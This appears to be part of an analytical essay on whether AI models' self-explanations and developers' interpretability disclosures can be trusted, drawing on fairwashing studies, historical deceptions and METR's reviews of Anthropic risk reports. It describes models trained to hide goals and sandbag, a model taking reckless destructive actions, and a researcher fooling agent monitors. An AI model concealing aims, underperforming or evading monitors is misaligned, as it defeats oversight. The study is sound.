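1. They used existing interpretability methods to answer questions about the model, such as which texts activate a given feature, what happens to the output if someone replaces a given activation, and whether the answer would change without a line such as "Hint: B".
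2. They trained copies of the model to give those answers, with a separate copy for each type of question.
3. They tested the copies on cases left out of the training.

The trained copy's descriptions of new features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. An untrained copy scored 40, and reusing the description of the most similar known feature scored 59. The training required only tens of thousands of examples.

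The study also tested something close to Wang's storyteller by training other models to describe the same features. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 74 at best, and Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70. The gap widened on complete activations, which are harder to describe. On a measure of how well each description predicted what the model responds to, the copy scored 50, the larger Llama 34 and Qwen 21. So a model seems to have some advantage in describing itself. But close relatives of the original did about as well as the copy, which suggests that the advantage comes from similar internals and not from anything that only the model can observe.

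This is a real record of accuracy, which a reductionist would ask of any witness, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers trained only the copy that gives the explanations, so the system that answers users is not the one that learned to report. The reference answers also come from imperfect tools. On one measure, the copy's descriptions did slightly better than the reference descriptions, which is encouraging about the copy but shows that the references contain mistakes. A model trained on the output of a less accurate tool could learn to repeat that tool's errors, and would then score well whenever the same tool was used to grade it.

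### From features to aims

People most want to ask a model what it is trying to do, but nobody has a known correct answer to check its reply against. A denial of harmful aims is reassuring only if a model with such aims would probably have admitted them. An excellent record on other questions doesn't show that it would admit harmful aims.

There are reasons to expect the record to carry over poorly. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of their three types of question, so their results don't show that learning to answer one type helps with another. Even among descriptions, performance fell as the task moved further from the training. When they changed one detail in a sentence and asked the copy to describe the resulting difference in activations, it scored 32, compared with 50 for complete activations. Explaining what a single change did inside the model is closer to what users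 want to know than describing a feature is.

Developers also have strong views about what a model should say about its aims, but none about how it should describe a particular feature. By Šekrst's standard, answers about aims therefore most need an intervention. A model with a harmful aim would also have a motive to lie about that aim, but not about its features.

In at least one case, researchers could check a model's account of itself against a known answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the automated graders used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when people asked about it directly, but interpretability methods found features related to it. Gurnee and colleagues later found the words "reward" and "bias" among the sayable patterns of a model trained in the same way, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed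 to write malicious code. Those words suggest that lack of access to the goal doesn't fully explain such a model's silence, but they don't settle whether it stays quiet out of habit or to protect the goal. Researchers could test this by varying whether silence helps the goal and seeing whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Models like these would let researchers check self-reports against known aims. Researchers could give many copies different aims, train them to report some kinds of aim, and test them on kinds left out of that training. Accurate reports on those kinds would be much better evidence than any number of correctly described features. But researchers would have given these models their aims deliberately, and an aim that a model picked up by accident during training might be less tidy and harder to put into words.

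It would also help to ask narrower questions than "What are your aims?", which doesn't meet Wang's demand to say what an answer would have to be right about. "Would you delete this log if nobody were going to read it?" meets that demand because researchers can stage the situation and compare the model's behavior with its answer, provided the model doesn't recognize that the situation is staged.

### When the developer reports the check

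Outsiders can run all these experiments on open models. A public website, Neuronpedia, already shows which sayable patterns are active in several of them. A user who doubts a closed model's explanation of itself can turn to interpretability evidence, but that evidence comes from the company that made the model. For example, Anthropic says in its June card that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it is aware of crossing a line as it does so.

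Outside experts sometimes get closer than that. Before Gurnee and colleagues published, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned Lindsey about the findings over several rounds. Anthropic changed the report partly in response. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mark the findings that came after their first draft. Their questions probably improved the study, but Dehaene and Naccache worked from what Anthropic told them, so their commentary is better evidence that the reasoning is sound than that the measurements are right.

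The two sources are also less independent than they seem, because the company that reports whether Claude's self-explanations are accurate also trained Claude to give them. If the company reported in a card that the model's account of its aims matched its internals, a suspicious reader would see both claims as coming from the same interested party. A report that the two disagree deserves more credence, because a developer trying to reassure people would have little reason to invent it. Interpretability findings about closed models are therefore more useful for undermining a model's self-explanations than for supporting them.

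Users can still check some explanations themselves. If a chatbot advises an employer to reject a job applicant because of a two-year gap in employment, the employer can delete the gap and ask again in several new conversations. If the advice stays the same, the gap did not decide it, unless some other fault would have been enough on its own. This is the hint test in reverse, and the employer can run it without access to the model's weights or relying on what the developer says. It works because the supposed reason is in the application, where the employer can edit it. Users can't check a model's account of its aims this way, because those aims are not in the text they type.

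## Whether manipulated disclosure can be told from honest disclosure

An employer can catch a chatbot's false explanation by deleting the reason it gave and asking again. A source that has staged or selected everything its audience sees is harder to catch. People have still exposed some such disclosures, and their methods suggest what readers of interpretability reports would need.

### A chess machine, a diesel engine and a leaderboard

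In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing machine, later called the Turk, at the court of Maria Theresa in Vienna. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat behind a large cabinet. Before a game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors and held a candle to the inside, and spectators saw clockwork and empty space. A chess master hidden inside slid out of the way as the doors opened, then worked the figure's arm during the game. The machine toured Europe and America for decades and beat most of its opponents.

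Many spectators suspected a trick but couldn't work out what it was by looking into the cabinet. In 1821 the English engineer Robert Willis argued that an adult could fit inside, and that the exhibitor's winding of the clockwork bore no relation to the number of moves the figure made. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe suspected a man named Schlumberger, who traveled with the machine and was never in sight during a game. The shows had stopped while he was ill. Poe also argued, wrongly, that a real machine would always win. By then a former operator had sold the secret to a French magazine, and in 1857 the son of the last owner published a full account. Kempelen's inspection left trusting spectators worse off than no inspection would have, because they went home believing they had checked the machine.

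Volkswagen hid software in its diesel cars that recognized laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. The cars therefore met the American limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. Regulators certified them, and Americans bought hundreds of thousands. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that expected American diesels to be clean, then paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. Results published in May 2014 showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after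 regulators threatened not to approve its next diesels.

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 was milder. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score put it in second place, but Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. The announcement did call the entry an "experimental chat version", but many readers thought the score belonged to the released model. Within days, users noticed that the model they had downloaded wrote quite differently from the one on the leaderboard. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and then tested the released version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

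A full account of the Turk took 87 years to appear, Volkswagen went uncaught for several years, and users questioned Meta's score within a few days. The difference seems to have depended mostly on how easily outsiders could get evidence that the discloser hadn't selected. Kempelen and his successors kept the cabinet to themselves, whereas anyone with the right equipment could measure a car's exhaust if they thought to do it. Meta had given the public a model that didn't match the impression its score had made.

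### Explanations that make a model look fair

A bank might reject loan applicants partly because of their sex and then explain its model in a way that leaves sex out. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) call this fairwashing in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. They take the term from a 2019 paper, which defined it as promoting the false perception that a company's model is fair. The bank might do this to avoid liability. Goethals and colleagues also discuss companies that choose explanations to increase their profits or to act on their own beliefs. They point out that such explanations can be technically correct, so a customer who checks only whether an explanation is true may never discover the problem.

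Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how far a company could go. They studied explanations in the form of simple models that imitate a complicated one. People usually judge such an explanation by its fidelity:

fidelity = cases in which the explanation and the model agree / all cases

The researchers also scored both the model and its explanation for unfairness. One of their four measures was the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a favorable answer:

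unfairness = |P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)|

A high fidelity score offers little protection against manipulation. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. An explanation that wrongly counts 10 of the rejected women as approved would report a gap of only 10 points. It would still match the model's decisions for 190 of the 200 people, giving it a fidelity of 95%, and a reader given only that score could not tell that all ten errors involved women.

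Aïvodji and colleagues found that this happens with real data. On four public datasets, they produced explanations less than half as unfair as the models they described. The explanations still matched the models' predictions in more than 92% of cases for American incomes, 96% for a Portuguese bank's marketing, 81% for reoffending in Florida and 90% for credit card defaults in Taiwan.

Explanations designed to satisfy one group of complainants mostly held up when tested on other people. Replacing the model didn't reliably expose them either. One misleading explanation that matched a neural network 95% of the time matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. The researchers suggested measuring how fair an explanation can look while still closely matching the model. If an unfair model has an explanation that looks very fair, then a fair-looking explanation is poor evidence that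 the model is fair. This measure helps an auditor judge the risk of manipulation, but it doesn't identify which explanations somebody has manipulated.

These five-year-old results concern fairly simple models that sort people into two classes. More recent work has found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Huang and Hooker, describing a 2025 study of insurance pricing, report that they could make a standard chart look neutral on drivers' age while barely changing the predictions for real customers. They advise companies to compare how the model treats different groups of customers, and they warn that such charts can mislead even when nobody intends it.

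### What newer detection methods can do

An auditor would be in the best position if it had the company's own code. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how much that helps in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a lender tells Alice that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The second explanation involves only one change, and the lender has said that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own standard it should have given her that one.

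Under one definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. An experiment tested this on American income data with a provider who avoided any explanation that mentioned sex or marital status.

1. The provider claimed to report the explanation that required the smallest overall change. The auditor reran the code for ten people and found better explanations that the provider had passed over, which exposed the selection.
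2. The provider claimed instead to report the explanation that changed the fewest facts about a person. The auditor checked ten people and found nothing wrong. Among the first hundred people, eight had a better explanation that the provider had not reported.
3. A provider who looks at all the explanations first can then announce whichever reasonable criterion favors the one it wants to give. The auditor may find no discrepancy at all, because the explanation really does come out on top.

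Measuring the quality of the explanations didn't help much either. Many explanation programs involve some randomness. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, and in 25 of them the restricted explanations changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones. Honest explanations vary so much that an auditor who relied on such scores would sometimes accuse an honest company of manipulation.

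An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better explanation, but ruling it out may require checking every explanation the company could have given. Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing the procedure beforehand is a better safeguard than trying to detect manipulation afterward. The same argument supports registering interpretability analyses in advance.

Some detection methods look more promising. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a measure called AXE. In a rerun of a well-known fairwashing attack, AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones. But the attack is several years older than AXE, so the test doesn't show how AXE would perform against an attack designed to evade it.

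*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies language models that classify text and explain their answers. Somebody had secretly tampered with the models so that they misclassified certain inputs. The tampering often changed the answer without producing an explanation that fitted the text, and this mismatch revealed the tampering. Disguised explanations were harder to catch, and a second check recovered only part of the lost signal. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". The researchers could tell fairly well whether an explanation had a basis in the text, and less well whether it supported the answer. Determining whether it had caused the answer remained an open problem.

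*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, goes further and argues that explanations produced after the fact can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Fairness in this sense depends on what would happen if someone's sex or race were different, and observation can't settle that without assumptions about causes. This is a good reason not to treat an explanation that shows no bias as proof that a model is fair, though explanations can still help to prove wrongdoing, as they did with the provider that broke its own rule.

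A second source of evidence is the more reliable improvement. Under European law, regulators may query a platform through an interface that the platform itself runs. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an auditor with no other source can't detect any manipulation that makes the answers meet the fairness threshold. More questions won't help, because the answers may come from a system that customers never use, just as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in laboratory tests than on the road.

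An auditor can check for manipulation by comparing the interface's answers with something the platform doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. This can work even if the comparison is sometimes wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 127 answers with a method that is right 94.2% of the time. An honest platform would produce about 7 mismatches because of the method's errors, while one that had altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a comparison with that accuracy on American income data and detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries.

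But the auditor must independently establish how many mismatches are normal. If the platform could persuade the auditor that its data are messy and that 15% of answers never match, 19 mismatches would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that letting the platform influence this figure makes the manipulation undetectable again. A developer that supplied the error rate of its own interpretability tool could hide manipulation in a similar way.

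Their paper also mentions that during the 2024 European elections, researchers found large discrepancies between the data from TikTok's official interface and what the public saw. They could notice this only because they had access to both. The discrepancies don't establish a motive, though, since a fault might have caused them.

Other researchers look for a second source of evidence in what the auditor already has. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) draws on the auditor's existing knowledge, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses statistical tests to look for signs that a company has altered the data it submits. These methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that has an auditor on its side, in which case the supposedly independent source is not independent.

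### Whether readers notice

Most people who read an explanation of a model will not rerun any code. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether 41 law students who knew something about bail decisions would notice a misleading explanation. The researchers built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend, and showed each student either the model or one of three explanations of it. All three explanations agreed with the model in at least 97% of cases. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

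| What the students saw | Mentioned race and gender | Mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four factors | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation with none of them | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation with only the acceptable factors | No | Yes | 88% |

The reasons the students gave show that they looked for race and gender and reacted strongly when they found them. But they couldn't tell whether the explanation had left something out, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations did not describe causes. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to put down to chance.

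Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students choose which explanations to explore, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people judge better when they can choose the question.

Technical training does not fully solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset and model with six common kinds of problem, and one of two popular interpretability tools. All 11 worked at Microsoft, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020). On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers had filled in some missing ages with the number 38, so the chart showed a sudden jump in income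 at that age. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw charts that presented the least important factors as the most important. This group was less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated its readiness as low. Vague unease often doesn't seem to be enough to make people act, although more experienced participants did better.

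Both studies are now history, in the sense that they predate today's chatbots and tested older kinds of explanation. They also leave open whether explanations usually make people more trusting. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, addressed this with 1,511 participants in two experiments. People predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved toward the AI:

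weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

A person who starts at 20%, hears 60% from the AI and settles on 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Some participants also saw which factors influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. This raised trust by about 0.1 standard deviations, though three of the four estimates were statistically compatible with no effect. Telling people after each prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations. The explanations were all honest, so the experiment does not test whether people can spot a false one. The results do suggest that seeing whether a system was right affects people's trust more than an explanation of how it works.

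However, outcome feedback also made people more erratic and improved accuracy only slightly. The share of responses that went beyond the AI's advice rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved in the opposite direction doubled to nearly 7%.

The law students' swings were much larger than these effects. One likely reason is that law students care very much whether a bail model uses race, while few people have strong views about which factors should predict a second date. An explanation may have little effect on trust in general but a large effect when it reveals or conceals the one thing a reader is worried about. A developer's report that it found no sign of deception in its model addresses a worry of this kind.

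A more recent study of explanations in ordinary language is more encouraging about readers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. They reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

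People partly relied on explanations instead of checking the evidence. Among those who got a real explanation, 55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. People who trusted the system less also relied more on the documents, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). Making the evidence easy to reach probably mattered a lot, since people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

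But the researchers had supplied the documents, removed the names of the sources and told participants to regard the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess how good a source was and gave more credit to documents with statistics in them. If a company had selected the documents to support a false verdict, the most conscientious readers would have studied them carefully and might well have been misled.

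### Where the exposing evidence came from

The cases suggest that people usually detect a manipulated disclosure through evidence the discloser did not choose. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's disclosure, and a downloadable model exposed Meta's. The law students mostly saw through the bail model once they could ask their own questions.

The provider that Hinns and colleagues caught is a counterexample, or close to one, because the auditor used only the provider's own code and stated criterion. Willis, too, drew his conclusions about the Turk from a show that the exhibitor had arranged, and the tampered classifiers' own explanations exposed the tampering. These disclosers controlled the material they handed over, but not everything that a careful person could work out from it. A detailed disclosure gives a dishonest source more chances to contradict itself, so an interpretability report with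 exact prompts, counts and code would deserve somewhat more credit than a vague one, even before anyone had checked it.

The disclosure would not deserve much more trust, because these exposures depended on mistakes. The provider could have avoided exposure by announcing a different criterion, and an exhibitor who had read Willis could have wound the clockwork more plausibly. Evidence from outside is harder to prepare for. Volkswagen knew what a laboratory test looked like, but it could not make its cars pass on every road without cleaning up their exhaust.

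Insiders can also tell manipulated disclosure from honest disclosure. A former operator of the Turk knew that the chess machine hid a human player because he had been that player, and an AI developer's researchers would know if their managers had left out an awkward finding. Outsiders would still have to decide whether to believe these insiders, unless the insiders provided documents that someone else could check.

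Known cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out the manipulations that nobody has discovered. Suppose there are 100 manipulated disclosures, and independent evidence is available for 20 of them. If people expose half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80, they will discover 14 in all. Independent evidence will have been available for 10 of those 14, or 71%, compared with 20% of all the manipulations. The remaining 86 will still look honest. A history of known deceptions therefore makes independent evidence seem more common than it is, and does not show how many deceptions succeeded.

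Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers create the manipulations themselves and can count how many an auditor misses. The results support the pattern, since auditors who relied on what a company gave them often missed the manipulation. An independent source helped, but the auditor still missed it 30% of the time. However, the experiments mostly concern simple decisions about loans or income, and they test only manipulations the researchers thought of. Nobody has similar figures for claims about what a large language model represents internally.

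The absence of known problems in a disclosure is therefore a reason to believe it only to the extent that people have tried to find them. If many people have been able to test a disclosure for years and have found nothing wrong, that is a good reason to believe it. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to test its interpretation of the browser-game session this way.

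## How far outside checks can replace the developer's word

Some outsiders can question Anthropic about its models. In the summer of 2025, the company wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that would later contribute to a catastrophe. It showed METR the unredacted report and some internal material, and METR agreed that the risk was low in an assessment published that October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also explains how METR got its information, so readers can see how much came from Anthropic.

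### The assurance checklist

METR began by listing the assumptions its assessment would depend on, then asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and to explain briefly. This assurance checklist covered things outsiders can't easily observe, such as whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests during training, and whether Anthropic knew anything else that researchers would consider essential. Several items concerned the model's written reasoning, including whether Anthropic had trained it to look legible or had penalized the model for mentioning deception or cheating there.

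METR took two steps to make it riskier for Anthropic to answer falsely. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that they could object to any they knew were false. It also planned private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR approach other employees. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

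One interview is a weak test. If one employee in five knows that an answer is false and would say so, an interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 20% chance of exposing the falsehood, and ten such interviews have an 89% chance.

A follow-up question from METR accomplished more, because it led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. This matters because a model that loses points for writing about bad intentions may learn to stop writing about them but still act on them, and people who monitor its reasoning would then see nothing wrong. METR's main remaining disagreement with Anthropic was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning without putting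 it into words, though METR thought this unlikely.

METR describes no independent check of the training, so Anthropic could probably have repeated its first answer without much risk. That makes its correction fairly good evidence of candor. But the correction also shows that a company can be wrong about how it trained its own model, even when answering a reviewer in writing. METR's question led to the discovery of the error, but METR depended on Anthropic to find it.

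METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. Those estimates help show whether a model might be unexpectedly capable. METR also had to accept Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy related to sabotage. Readers can check even less, because METR can't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. However, METR could compare the public report with the unredacted one, and it told readers that the public version marks every redaction, which nobody could have checked without access to both texts.

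### What the 2026 reviews added

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, after asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks several objections as resolved or less serious because of information Anthropic gave METR privately. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic check of that 4% and that those tasks didn't seem more worrying than the rest. A reader who finds this reassuring is trusting METR's judgment about whether to believe Anthropic.

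Anthropic also told METR that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the company's other experiments.

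METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment, which relied partly on interpretability, had found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. But METR was "uncertain" about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The model might have recognized that the tests were artificial, and METR already knew of some milder misbehavior that the assessment had missed. The nonpublic evidence METR lists is the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to its questions. That material let METR judge Anthropic's reasoning about its interpretability findings but not repeat the measurements.

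In a second review, in May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research, but rejected its evidence. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, Anthropic said, believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of them had first answered differently. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted them all as saying no, although one never directly answered the question. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so even 16 such answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

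METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's original evidence. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had performed poorly enough in METR's own evaluations, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Outside evidence replaced the developer's word in this case because the claim was about what the model can do, which people outside the company can observe. Months of public use would not show whether a model internally registers that it is making up a test run.

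METR came closest to checking something for itself when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that current models would find this very hard to do, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR didn't have to take Anthropic's word for these results, though the public still has to trust METR's account of them.

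### Testing the auditors

An auditor with full access may still miss what it is looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit to test how well auditors do when the experimenters know the right answer. They gave teams different kinds of access to the version of Claude described earlier, which had a hidden objective of exploiting biases in automated graders. The teams looked for that objective without knowing what it was.

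Auditors found the planted behavior, and AI auditors also found it in a later study. METR did not find this surprising, especially where the auditors had access to the training data, because the behavior was broad, common, easy to trigger and strange. It doubted that the result was much evidence about whether auditors could find subtle or rare faults. Anthropic had cited these experiments to support its own assessments of Opus 4, and METR thought Anthropic might have overstated the experiments' strength as evidence.

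*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, is a larger test with more varied faults. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country, and were trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counts as a success if any guess is right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most effective tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, and required no access to activations. Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that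 had learned from example conversations. One technique, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Giving an auditor a model's weights does not guarantee a better audit. This result may partly reflect the limitations of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed to use useful evidence that some tools turned up. Stronger models or experienced people might do better.

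Real faults may also be harder or easier to find than planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help in games with planted faults would also help with behaviors that arise naturally. Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a team looking for models that concealed their abilities classified only one of five models correctly, and only two of five when it could also train them.

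These figures limit what people can conclude from a clean audit. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of hiding a plan, a clean result would lower that chance to about 4% if the auditor matched the best tool in *AuditBench*, and to about 7% if the auditor only talked to the model.

### What auditors have to assume

Audits differ in how much they rely on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and has to assume less.

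| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor must still assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with one system, and limited internal information | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of access, internal records and staff interviews | The parts examined are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
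| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, access to all models' internals, and authority to examine anything of concern | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate cheating, including unannounced inspections | Nobody has compromised the hardware supply, broken the cryptography or invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

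An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it can't detect intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's October review as an example of AAL-1. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can detect cherry-picked results. This would help with the selective publication that makes system cards hard to interpret, but the auditor could still miss a long-running effort to hide something. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, and deceiving the auditors would require tampering with their monitoring or getting several parties to collude.

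White-box access, permission to examine a model's weights and activations, usually begins at AAL-3. By that standard, the audits companies undergo today don't include access to the weights and activations that an interpretability report is about. But a developer could have one finding checked without opening up the whole company. It could give a laboratory the snapshot from the browser-game session, the trained measuring tool and the transcripts, and let the laboratory choose what to test. This would be much narrower than an AAL-3 audit and probably much cheaper.

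In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that heavy investment by companies and governments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027. METR's weeks inside Anthropic and its four-company assessment, from which a company could withdraw silently, look like progress toward AAL-2. Neither seems to have given METR the authority to examine whatever it wanted, which AAL-3 requires. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust has not asked for one.

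Companies can also refuse an auditor's requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because the auditor knows what it asked for and can report that the company refused.

### Cryptographic proof and secure hardware

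A developer may refuse because it fears that an auditor will leak its weights. Cryptography and secure hardware offer a way to prove something about a model without showing it to anyone. In outline, a check with a secure chip could work like this:

1. The developer runs the model's weights through a hash function and publishes the result. This commits it to those weights, because changing even one of them would produce a different hash.
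2. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that carries out the analysis, and publish its hash too.
3. A chip with a sealed area, called a secure enclave, loads the weights and the program. Neither side can see or alter what happens inside.
4. The chip produces the result with a digital signature, using a key that its manufacturer built in. The signature shows that this program, run on these weights, gave this result.

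A zero-knowledge proof can do a similar job without a special chip. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle for a very large model.

For the browser-game session, either method could prove that Anthropic's tool generated "never actually ran it in the session" from the committed snapshot. That would rule out Anthropic having invented the phrase or taken it from a different model, as happened by mistake with the quotation in its April card.

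The proof would not show that the phrase was true, because the signature would be just as valid for the output of the deliberately mistrained tool described earlier. It also would not show that the developer chose the analysis fairly. The developer could secretly try every analysis first, which would get around the chip just as it would get around registration. This would be much harder if auditors chose the analyses after the developer had committed to the weights.

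Customers would also need to know that the committed model is the one answering them. In principle, the developer could run its whole service on secure chips and attach a signature to every answer. This would take far more work than checking one snapshot, and the developer would have to publish a new hash whenever it updated the model.

Trials so far have been small. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenMined's software on secure enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips. The setup was meant to let an evaluator test a model while protecting both sides' secrets. It is encouraging that both organizations tried it, but the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a full-sized model serving customers.

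### Whether trust grows or only moves

Each of these checks replaces trust in the developer with trust in someone or something else. A reader who accepts METR's review trusts METR, which in turn trusts Anthropic on the points it couldn't verify. Accepting a signature from a secure chip means trusting the manufacturer to have built the chip properly and protected its keys. A zero-knowledge proof comes closest to removing trust, because anyone with the skill can check it, as with the curve seeds, but the reader still needs reason to believe that the program measures what its name suggests.

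Moving trust from the developer to a chipmaker can still give people better reasons for belief. Anthropic gains directly if the public believes its model is safe. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and wants them to prosper, but it has little to gain from falsifying one analysis and would lose a great deal if customers learned that its signatures were worthless. A reader who knew only this would have more reason to believe the signed result than Anthropic's own statement.

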